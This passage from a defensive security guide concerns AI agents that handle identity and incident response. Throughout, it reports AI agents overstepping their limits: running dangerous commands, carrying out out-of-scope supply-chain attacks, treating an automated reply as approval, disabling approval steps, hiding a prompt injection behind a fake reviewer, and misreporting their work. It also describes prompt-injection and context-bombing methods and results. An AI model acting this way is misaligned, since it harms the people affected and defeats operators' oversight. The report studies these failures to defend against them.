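| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% |

Sonnet 4.6 ran no planted commands in 160 runs, though that doesn't prove it never would. It flagged most of the attacks but still ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 runs, possibly because the planted text prompted it to look for something to repair. The figures in the third column can't all be attributed to the attacks, since some models, including Opus 4.6, also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs.

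In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised part of a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address it would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. A company that counts how often its agent raises an alarm about injected text would record this as a success, so it needs to count the actions the agent takes after the alarm.

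Disguising the instructions helped the attacker here too. In five attempts with each text, GPT-4o always obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure and never obeyed one that openly announced an override. When Devstral obeyed, its stated reason was that the logs documented the solution. Operations staff do write fixes into logs and tickets, so trusting such a passage is partly reasonable for a model that has learned to use those fixes.

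Telling the models to investigate but not make fixes reduced the hijack rate to 30.0% for Llama 3.3, 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and below 1% for the other six. This instruction is useful for an agent that only writes reports, but the distribution company can't use it because it wants its agent to disable accounts. The instruction is also weaker than removing the tool, since Llama's hijack rate was still 30%.

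Shah wrote all the attack texts himself and identified dangerous commands by matching patterns he had not validated. His agents could run arbitrary commands, which few security products would allow. The rates are therefore a poor forecast for the account-response agent, but they are useful for comparing the models because all eight were tested on the same texts.

### Filters and sanitisers

Several companies sell input filters, classifiers that check text for signs of prompt injection before the model reads it. Shah ran his 32 attack texts through filters of this kind. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so he could not score it. The filters caught the same texts when he presented them without the surrounding log. He attributes the failure to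 the timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a planted command look like normal operational writing.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with false diagnoses. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt, missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but this is little reassurance because a filter that almost never flags anything will raise few false alarms. The two studies used different texts and different kinds of agent, so the failures are unlikely to come from one researcher's choice of wording.

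Lists of forbidden phrases have the same weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against them because an attacker can endlessly rephrase a request. A false diagnosis may contain no suspicious phrase.

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text whether or not it looks hostile. Their sanitiser, AIOpsShield, works in four steps:

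1. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends the application malformed requests with a unique marker in every field it can change.
2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write.
3. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record, to separate those fields from the trusted ones. The tool tests the template on random text and asks for a new draft if it fails.
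4. When the agent requests telemetry, the tool replaces the contents of each untrusted field with a neutral label such as "User 12". The same contents always get the same label, and human analysts can still read the original.

The researchers repeated their attacks with the sanitiser in place, and none succeeded. They also checked whether the agent still did its job by giving it 12 faults to detect, locate, explain or repair, three times each and with no attacker present. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the sanitiser and 17 of 36 with it. The loss was negligible, but this was not a demanding test because the agent failed half the runs even without the sanitiser.

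The sanitiser protects only the fields that the first two steps find. It can miss records with no regular structure, and it does not protect against a malicious tool or another poisoned source. The perfect score also comes from attacks that the researchers designed before they built the defence. They reported no tests against attackers who knew how the defence worked, but they argue that a defender who can read the application's code has the advantage in finding the exposed fields.

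This treatment partly suits identity logs. If someone sprays passwords across 300 accounts, the labels still show 300 different users and one internet address. Ordinary code can check each user name against the directory and label only those that match no account, so the agent still knows whose account to disable. Replacing browser descriptions loses more useful information, because an odd browser may be a clue. The program could instead reduce each description to an entry on a short list of known browsers.

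Incident tickets are a harder case because they are read for what the employee wrote. AIOpsShield relies on the assumption that outsiders' text matters little for diagnosing IT faults. That assumption is weaker in security work, where the wording of a request is sometimes the only sign of an attack. The distribution company could leave tickets to the analysts and keep them away from the agent that disables accounts.

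Another option is to change how programs write telemetry. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a format in which programs emit typed values instead of sentences and keep raw strings behind a boundary, away from the agents that reason over the data. This would remove the need to recover structure from text, but every system that feeds the agent would have to adopt the format. Koutidis and colleagues' design uses a proxy to handle text planted in telemetry and a separate validator to block actions an attacker might still induce.

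### Can better models solve the problem?

Training affects how easily a model is hijacked. In Shah's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 read the same logs, and their hijack rates differed by 86 percentage points. Crude commands, which earlier research treated as strong attacks, now fail even against a small model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two programs that learn to write injections by trial and error never succeeded against the leading models, so they had nothing to learn from. If these trends continue, successful injections might become rare.

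David C argues that the problem lies in how language models work. A programmer can send a database its instructions and its data separately, so the database never runs the data as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training can make it less likely to follow a stranger's instructions but can't rule this out. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

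*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The gap supports the case for training, but every model failed sometimes, and some strategies worked across several model families.

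A low rate per attempt protects a company less than it seems to, because an attacker who writes into logs can try again for free. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, and the competition did not use sign-in logs. Even so, an attack success rate that seems excellent for a chatbot may be too high for an agent that reads thousands of hostile records a night.

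In the most relevant test of a late-2026 model, Canale (2026, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*) simulated a large company's network and had two Google models sort its security alerts. Fixed texts that resembled instructions caused one wrong closure by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, and none by Gemini 4. He then had another model act as the attacker, which wrote text into the fields an intruder controls, saw only whether the alert was closed, and tried again.

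Within eight attempts, this attacker got flash-lite to close 56% of the alerts it would otherwise have passed on. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt and no more in the next three. The stronger model was harder to fool, but 17% is about four alerts out of 24, so the true rate could be well above or below that. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the engineering team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair. The models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, but this helped little because the cover stories gave false information rather than commands.

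An intruder in the clerk's account could tell roughly what each verdict was, because the account-response agent leaves his session alive if it accepts his story and signs him out if it doesn't. After being signed out, he can try a different story on another account.

Canale got better results when a fixed rule limited what the model could decide. In his complete system, alerts above a set risk score went straight to analysts, bypassing the model. Over three simulated periods, that rule and a direct route for severe signals covered 102 of the 127 detected attacks. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it hid none of them from the analysts, partly because most attacks raised several alerts. The adaptive attacker also tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. In three further simulated periods, however, Gemini 4 hid four attacks without an adaptive attacker. Overall, the results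 support the fixed rule in the distribution company's threat model, which sends high-risk alerts to an analyst whatever the agent concludes, but they come from one researcher's simulation.

Attackers can also exploit some safety training. Tracebit, which sells decoys, planted short texts in fake credentials to trigger safety refusals in AI agents attacking a test network. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of ordinary runs and in none of the runs with the planted text. Across the five models tested, the rate fell from 57% to 5%, according to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*.

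Tracebit used the method for defence, but an intruder could put similar text in a log to make a defensive agent refuse to finish its investigation. The Indian Express also reports that the security firm Socket found planted text designed to shut down AI-assisted malware analysis. Even if the agent obeys no planted command, its refusal leaves the intruder in the system. The distribution company can reduce this risk by having the agent's program wake the analyst whenever the agent refuses.

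Developers are still looking for failures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists public injection competitions up to August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. The evidence so far suggests that training can make crude commands succeed very rarely and forged authority less effective. False diagnoses are different, because even a model that kept instructions and data perfectly apart would still have to decide whether a statement in the data was true. Human analysts sometimes misjudge this too. A more resistant model is worth choosing, but it doesn't replace limits on what the agent may do.

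David C passes on a rule for setting those limits: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone on the internet can write a user name into a sign-in log, so under this rule the account-response agent could not disable any account. If the company deploys the agent anyway, it accepts the risk that a stranger will sometimes influence what the agent does. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

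## Whose authority the agent acts on

David C's rule is hard to apply to the account-response agent because the agent has one set of permissions but reads text from many people. The directory checks whether the agent's service principal is allowed to make each call. The call contains nothing about the person whose words prompted it, so the directory can't check whether that person was entitled to the result.

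### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's users ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. A user could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in the system folder where it was installed, and the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that folder.

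The folder also held Tymshare's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. If the compiler refused file names in other folders, it would block users who often have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing only the system folder would block some users with legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would leave the folder's other sensitive files unprotected, along with any added later. The code was correct when the engineers wrote it and became unsafe when they added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which to use for a particular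 file.

An agent that resets credentials on request can also end up using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the distribution company lets its agent act on requests in employees' incident tickets. A warehouse worker writes that the finance manager has lost her phone and that her new password should go to the address in the ticket. He isn't permitted to reset anyone's credentials, but the agent is, so the directory accepts the call. The ticket contains no disguised command, and the model handles it as the kind of request it was deployed for. The company could refuse every request about someone else's account, but that would also turn away employees reporting that a colleague is locked out.

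Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose, for each file, between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for his output file instead of a name. He could not do the same for the billing file because he would have no capability for it.

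The company can approximate this for its agent. When an alert about the clerk arrives, ordinary code can give the agent's tools permission to change only the clerk's account. A planted instruction to disable the finance manager's account then has no effect. The protection is weaker when one alert covers several hundred accounts, as in password spraying, and it doesn't prevent the agent from wrongly disabling the clerk's account.

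### A person's login, the agent's own identity, or both

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent an analyst's password or signed-in session. The agent can then do everything she can, and the directory's log attributes its actions to her. If the wrong account is disabled, the log alone won't show whether she or the agent did it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines impersonation, which lets an agent act as an analyst with more control than if she shared her password. A server issues the agent a token that identifies only the analyst, and any service that receives the token treats the agent as her. The server can limit the token to certain permissions, a short period or a single use.

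The account-response agent currently has its own identity, so the company can tell its actions from the analysts' in the log and withdraw its permissions without affecting anyone else's. But the agent has the same authority no matter who makes a request, which was also the problem with the compiler.

In the third arrangement, delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives a token that also names the person it acts for. A service can then require both the agent and the person to have the necessary right.

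| Arrangement | Identity in the directory's log | Can act overnight with nobody present | Warehouse worker asks for the finance manager's reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's login | Analyst | Yes, while the login remains valid | Succeeds, because the analyst has the right |
| Agent's own identity | Agent | Yes | Succeeds, because the agent has the right |
| Delegation from the worker | Worker and agent | Only if he delegated earlier | Fails, because the worker lacks the right |

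Delegation doesn't suit the alert at 02:10, since nobody has asked the agent to do anything. Before going to bed, the on-call analyst could delegate her authority for the whole night. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token, a credential for obtaining further tokens, when the user is absent. But the log would then attribute the agent's decisions to the analyst, although she was asleep and never saw them.

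It is more accurate to use the agent's own identity for alerts and delegation for requests. Developers must then make sure the agent never retries a refused request under its own identity. Otherwise, the warehouse worker would get the reset that a service had just denied him.

### One delegated reset, token by token

Suppose that, on the morning after the attack, the analyst uses the agent's control panel to request new credentials for the clerk. The company runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and a reset service, which changes passwords and second factors. Under the token exchange standard, the request involves three tokens:

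1. The analyst signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies her. This is the subject token. It can include a "may act" claim, which states that the account-response agent may act for her.
2. The agent's program obtains a token that identifies the agent. This is the actor token.
3. The program sends both tokens to the authorisation server, along with the name of the reset service and the permission it wants. If the server approves, it issues a third token for the program to present to the reset service.

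A claim is a named piece of information inside a token. The third token would contain these:

| Claim | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | Identifies the server that issued the token |
| Audience | The reset service | Identifies the service that should accept it |
| Subject | The analyst | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| Actor | The account-response agent | Identifies the party using the token |
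| Scope | Reset credentials | Limits what the token permits |
| Expiry | 09:05, five minutes after issue | Limits how long the token works |

This is delegation because of the actor claim. If the program had sent only the analyst's token, the standard would have allowed only impersonation, and the reset service would have had no sign that an agent was involved.

The authorisation server can verify that both input tokens are genuine and current. It can use the "may act" claim and its own policy to decide whether this agent may act for this analyst. It should also require the agent's program to authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that, without this check, anyone who holds a stolen token can exchange it for others.

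The reset service can verify the third token's signature, audience, expiry and scope. It can also check whether its own rules allow both the analyst and the agent to reset the clerk's credentials. It does not receive the conversation in the control panel.

The reset service may need to call another service, such as one that manages second factors. It exchanges the token again, and the new token lists the reset service as the current actor, with the agent nested beneath it as an earlier one. The standard forbids the receiving service from using earlier actors in access decisions, because they are included only as history. The reset service therefore has to enforce any rule that no AI agent may reset an administrator's second factor, because the agent is still the current actor there.

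The scope in this example has a serious weakness, because it permits resets without naming the clerk. The standard leaves the meaning of each scope to the service, so the company could define one that covers a single account. Requests for several services also need care, because a program that requests permission to read and to reset at two services is requesting both permissions at both.

Revoking the analyst's session may not cancel the third token either. The exchange creates no lasting link between the input tokens and the new one, and Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether to pass on a revocation. If an intruder has taken over the analyst's account, a delegated token can keep working after the company revokes the session. The five-minute expiry limits this risk, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts one minute.

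### What SPIFFE adds, and what no token can show

The actor token is only as reliable as the method the program used to obtain it. If the program signs in with a secret from a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can obtain the same token.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) reduces this risk. Booth and colleagues describe it as a framework for issuing and managing cryptographic identities for workloads, which are running programs. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks a program before giving it an identity. This step, called attestation, can include checking which machine the program runs on and which operating-system account it uses. The program then receives a short-lived credential, so developers don't need to store a permanent secret with it. An attacker who copies a configuration file therefore gets much less, but one who controls the running program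 can still use its credential.

SPIFFE identifies the program around the model and doesn't assess the text the model has read. If a planted log entry misleads the model, the program still passes attestation because it is the same program on the same machine.

Delegation has a similar limit, because the analyst's token shows that she signed in and that the agent may act for her, but not that she asked for this particular reset. She might have asked the agent to review open tickets, and text in one of them might have led the model to choose the clerk's account. Every signature would still be valid, and the reset service would identify an authorised analyst and an authorised agent.

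The company can close part of this gap by not letting the model choose the account. The analyst selects the clerk's account in the control panel, ordinary code passes that selection to the authorisation server, and the server puts the account's identifier in the token. A misled model then cannot use the token on anyone else's account. But a caller pretending to be the clerk may have deceived the analyst, and no token can show whether a correctly authenticated person had a good reason for the request.

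### Meta's account-recovery assistant

Account recovery is especially hard to secure because a person who has lost their credentials cannot sign in, and so has no subject token for delegating authority to the agent. Meta had this problem with High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the requester's email address matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to addresses that had never belonged to the account holders. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and sign in, unless the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication.

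Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, dates the exposure from 17 April to 31 May. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta calls that figure an upper bound because some of the sign-ins may have come from the real owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report of about 34,000 affected users, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised. The counts of 20,225 and 34,000 may therefore describe different groups.

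Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. A video they released appears to show one of them asking the assistant to link a target's account to a new email address. The assistant then sent that address a code that allowed a password reset.

Meta and outside experts explain the failure differently. In its letter, Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the tool itself worked as intended. The experts, in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times as *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), say attackers used prompt injection to get the chatbot to reset credentials without independent proof of identity. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift says Meta gave the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

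The video supports Meta's explanation in one respect, because it shows a plain request rather than a disguised command. However, it comes from the attackers, and Meta did not answer Krebs on Security's questions about it. Meta's defence of the tool is also rather narrow, since the recovery system as a whole could send a reset link to an address that a stranger had just typed. On either account, the assistant was a confused deputy, because Meta's system used its own authority to reset a password for a stranger who had no right to reset it.

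A more resistant model would not have reliably fixed the problem, because the model could identify the requester only by his own claim. The reliable check is to have ordinary code compare the new address with the one on file before it sends anything. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users verify their identity. In its letter, Meta promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool, and in a notice a week later it told users that it had fixed the bug.

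The attackers said their method failed against accounts that used two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security. The distribution company would not have that safeguard if its account-response agent made the same mistake, because the agent can reset the second factor along with the password. The analyst's call to the number in the personnel records is therefore essential. If the company automates that step, it needs another source of proof that the requester can't supply or edit.

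### The Entra role that reached beyond agents

A company also has to control who manages its agents' identities. Microsoft created an Entra role called Agent ID Administrator for this job, as part of a preview platform that gives AI agents their own entries in the directory. According to Microsoft's documentation, the role applied only to objects related to agents.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* disclosed in April 2026 that someone with the role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add credentials to a service principal and sign in as it, with all its permissions. In a test, Silverfort, which sells identity security products, used an account with this role to take over a service principal that held Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in Entra.

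The cause appears to be how Microsoft built agent identities. Some are a special kind of service principal, and the role included permission to change their owners. Silverfort believes that Entra did not restrict this permission to agents' service principals. Silverfort inferred this from outside Microsoft, but it is consistent with another test, in which Entra blocked Silverfort from taking ownership of application objects (the separate records that define how an app is configured).

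To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed control of an account with the Agent ID Administrator role. Gaining more permissions also required a service principal with greater permissions than the attacker already had. The role was not yet widely used, but Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer directories it examined. Slightly more than half of those directories already used agent identities, and almost half of that group had more than 100. These figures cover only one vendor's customers.

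Administrators also had reason to underestimate the role. Microsoft's documentation described it as privileged, but the Entra interface did not mark it that way. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct the discrepancy.

Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and the full rollout of the fix on 9 April 2026. Entra now blocks the role from changing the owners of service principals unrelated to agents.

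For the distribution company, the flaw would have made a graph of reachable authority wrong even if every entry matched Microsoft's documentation. The graph would have shown no arrow from the role to the company's ordinary service principals, although the role's holder could take them over. A company can find such errors by testing in a separate directory whether a role can do things it should not. Silverfort recommends alerts for ownership changes on service principals and audits of new credentials on them. Both would still help if another role had a similar flaw.

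After the fix, people who hold the role can still manage agent identities, as Microsoft intended. If the company registers the account-response agent as an agent identity, it must protect those people as carefully as it protects the agent.

### Do agents need new identity standards?

Booth and colleagues propose starting with existing standards. Besides OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, their list includes OpenID Connect, which carries information about who has signed in. It also includes the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents users, objects and policies as a graph and supports delegation directly. Together, these standards could cover the account-response agent's identity from registration to removal.

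The case for relying on existing identity standards is that agents need many of the same things as other programs, including a distinct identity, limited permissions and a record of whom they act for. Existing products already support many of these standards, and engineers know their common failures. With an entirely new system, engineers would have to learn the common failures from scratch.

Existing standards still leave room for incompatible designs. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal for the OAuth standards group, that the actor claim is a useful building block but that no specification defines its use consistently across different kinds of token. The standards also lack a consistent way to classify the actor. A service may receive a token showing that "account-response-agent" is acting for the analyst, but not whether that name belongs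 to an AI agent, a nightly script or a person. A company that wants stricter rules for AI agents would have to maintain its own list of them.

In *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, McGuinness argues that the necessary parts exist but lack a shared profile, an agreed set of rules for using them, so he does not want a new claim. Some products infer delegation from context or from the name of the program that requested the token. He accepts that this may work inside a single product but not between products that rely on a common standard. The distribution company could manage without the profile while its agent calls only the company's own reset service, but it would need something like it if agents from one vendor began to call services from another.

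The stronger case for new standards comes from questions that Booth and colleagues leave open. They ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, how to connect its identity to the person who approved them, and whether its permissions can change automatically when it gains new tools. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that the agent has assembled from several sources. A user might be allowed to see each source but not what the sources reveal together.

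A standard field for recording an agent's intent would help investigators compare what the agent was trying to do with what it did. If the model filled in that field, it would be poor grounds for granting access, because a model that had accepted a false diagnosis would give a believable reason for the wrong action. A record of what the approving person chose would be better evidence, and a standard format could let services from different vendors check it.

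NIST's project may settle some of the practical questions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, whose comment period closed on 2 April 2026. Galluzzo, who helped write the concept paper, still describes the demonstration project as a plan. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology and to pass lessons to standards bodies. The first version would cover agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources.

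## Harmful actions without an attacker

An agent can use a delegated token that correctly identifies the analyst, agent and service, and still lock out an employee who did nothing wrong. This can happen without planted text, a stolen credential or a deceived help desk. The agent can misjudge what happened, act on the wrong account, or do more than the company asked, and each of these failures needs a different check.

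### Wrong diagnosis, wrong target, wrong scope

A wrong diagnosis occurs when the agent misreads the evidence. For example, a clerk flies to a trade fair and signs in from his hotel, and the agent mistakes the sign-in for an intrusion and disables his account. Disabling the account would have been correct if there had been an intrusion.

Even an accurate agent will make this mistake often if most alerts are false. Let b be the share of alerts that are real, d the share of real intrusions the agent recognises, and f the share of harmless alerts it mistakes for intrusions. If it disables an account whenever it sees an intrusion, the share of lockouts that are mistaken is

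f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db)

Suppose the distribution company gets 1,000 sign-in alerts a month and 20 are real intrusions. An agent that recognises 95% of the real ones and misjudges 2% of the others will disable 19 compromised accounts and about 20 uncompromised ones. It judges nearly 98% of alerts correctly, yet about half of its lockouts hit employees whose accounts were not compromised. Halving the false-positive rate f to 1% reduces that share to about a third.

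An agent can diagnose an incident correctly and still act on the wrong account. It might find an intruder in a clerk's account and then disable the account of a colleague with almost the same name. This locks out the colleague and leaves the intruder with access. An analyst who reads only the agent's reasoning will find nothing wrong with it. Limiting the agent's tools to the account in the alert prevents this mistake and also stops the agent from following planted instructions about other accounts.

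An agent exceeds its scope when it does something the company has not authorised, even if the directory allows it. Suppose the instructions let the agent act only on accounts where the attacker's password worked. The agent confirms the intrusion in the clerk's account, then resets the credentials of all 300 accounts the attacker tried, reasoning that this is safer. The directory accepts each reset because the service principal is permitted to make it. The analysts then have to phone 300 employees to restore their access, although the attacker got into only one account.

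### Dangerous commands after harmless logs

Shah measured how often debugging agents issue dangerous commands when nobody is attacking them. Alongside his attack texts, he gave the eight models ten harmless records. Some described ordinary errors, and others were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs staff had already made, to test whether a model would repeat those repairs. He again ran each model five times per record under three sets of instructions.

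| Model | Runs with a dangerous command, out of 50: fixes allowed | Fixes ordered | Fixes forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resistance to planted commands did not predict restraint on harmless logs. Opus 4.6 obeyed few of Shah's planted commands but had the second-worst record on harmless logs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed more than half of the planted commands but issued only one dangerous command in 50 harmless runs. Shah attributes this to differences in whether models treat operational text as instructions or as information. A company that chooses its model on injection tests alone could end up with one that makes too many changes when there is no attack.

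Shah's program counted commands as "dangerous" if they matched patterns such as permission changes and destructive operations. The instructions allowed repairs, so some of these commands may have been reasonable repairs. Llama's count fell when the instructions ordered fixes, but with only ten records, this could easily be chance.

Instructing the models not to make fixes reduced the rate of harmful actions to zero for every model. Even if the 50 runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The instruction also worked better here than against planted commands, some of which Llama still carried out.

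Closed tickets in identity work closely parallel the resolved incidents. A ticket may record that an analyst disabled the warehouse manager's account last month during a false alarm. An agent that reads the ticket while handling a new alert might disable the account again, even though the ticket is accurate.

### Agents that exceed their scope

Most published measurements of agents exceeding their scope come from tests of hacking skill, in which evaluators state which systems the agent may touch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it tested on such tasks cheated at least some of the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action towards the task's goal as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

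On 28 September, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. AISI's post, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, covers attempts to insert malicious code into software that other people use and that was outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the share of runs with a completed attack was 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

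AISI then changed the instructions to confine the model to a list of local systems and rule out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Eastern Eye reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway because it judged the action harmless or found no explicit ban. More precise instructions may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

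Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the account-response agent asks to reset an administrator's credentials while the on-call analyst is asleep, it must not treat an out-of-office message as approval.

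These percentages are not a forecast for defensive agents. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block attacks. But these filters may not help much with identity work, because a needless password reset looks like ordinary administration. AISI also used information from earlier incidents, so it was looking for a known kind of failure, and it cautions that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

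Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in another simulation, which covered 54,218 tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags in the more serious categories for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, so the risk appears to depend heavily on the setting.

Some of the 34 cases resemble what a privileged identity agent could do. In one, the model bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in a database. In another, it extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. It also enabled every available action, turned off the approval step for each, and then scheduled an automation. Astra was flagged for credential searching more often than Sol, even though Astra had fewer flags overall.

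### An evaluation that reached real organisations

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's evaluations took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The incident is useful for judging what causes such events because both the operator and a vendor have published accounts of it, although it did not happen in production and the agents had been assigned to act as attackers.

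The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final piece of data. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It counts 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the rest to another laboratory's models. The software developer Simon Willison says most involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one event, an agent submitted a code change containing a hidden prompt injection, then used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed the code.

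In a statement quoted by Willison, AISI says it gave the agents internet access on purpose and that they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison finds the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI said active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

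According to OpenAI, the models did not follow instructions, while AISI's description of the set-up suggests that the operator could have withheld some of the access. Both can be true. AISI did not attribute everything to its own configuration, and in October it published a further analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

In four other incidents, which Anthropic investigated, an evaluation partner told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore had false information about where its actions would take effect, so these cases are closer to acting on the wrong target than to knowingly exceeding its scope. An identity agent could fail in the same way if engineers told it that it was working in a test directory while its credential still gave it access to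 the real one.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model could continue with a task without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also reportedly less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done.

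*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the Journal did not name them, so the size of the decline is unknown outside the company.

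The same model had become better at finishing tasks, and Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The account-response agent presents the same difficulty. If the directory rejects its request to disable an account, an agent that gives up leaves the intruder signed in, but a more persistent agent might request administrator rights that the case does not justify.

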